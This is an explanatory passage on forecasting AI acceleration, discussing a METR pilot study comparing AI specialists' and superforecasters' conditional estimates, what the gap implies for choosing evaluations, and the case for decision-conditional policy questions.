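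METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study of such forecasts, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions, estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. More exactly, the question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They then answered again on the assumption that AI had become better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month:

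| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no assumption | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Bengio and colleagues cite this study and say that forecasters' estimates rose to 18%, but only the superforecasters' did, while the specialists' median barely moved.

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. That is true if AI succeeds. If it fails, the groups could end up further apart. Suppose the superforecasters thought success had a 30% chance. For their overall estimate to be 8%, they must have given about 4% to an acceleration if AI fails:

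0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × 4% ≈ 8%

If the specialists thought success had an even chance, the same calculation gives them 19.5% after a failure. The gap between the groups would then be more than 15 points, compared with 12 at the start. (The medians of a group do not have to obey this rule exactly, so these figures are only a guide.)

The study also suggests which measurements are worth paying for. Both groups said they would learn little from a superhuman score on RE-Bench, which has day-long tasks, partly because many of them already expected AI to achieve it by 2027. A test helps forecasters only if they are unsure of the result and it could change their forecast. By that standard, a laboratory with money for one new evaluation should test AI on month-long research projects that have no clear score, even though this would cost far more than another set of coding problems.

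Eighteen people is a very small sample, and METR calls the results suggestive. The superforecasters and specialists agreed on one step but not on the next. The superforecasters gave less than a 0.5% chance to each of four extreme social outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the specialists' medians were above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close that gap.

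Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask conditional questions about decisions, because a government can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether any action would change that chance. A question meant to guide policy has to specify why a bottleneck appears as well as how severe it is. Suppose a forecaster says an Automated Coder will arrive three years later if spending on chips stops growing. Spending might stop because investors are disappointed with AI, which would be a sign that AI is improving slowly. If a government capped spending while AI was improving quickly, the delay might be much shorter than three years.
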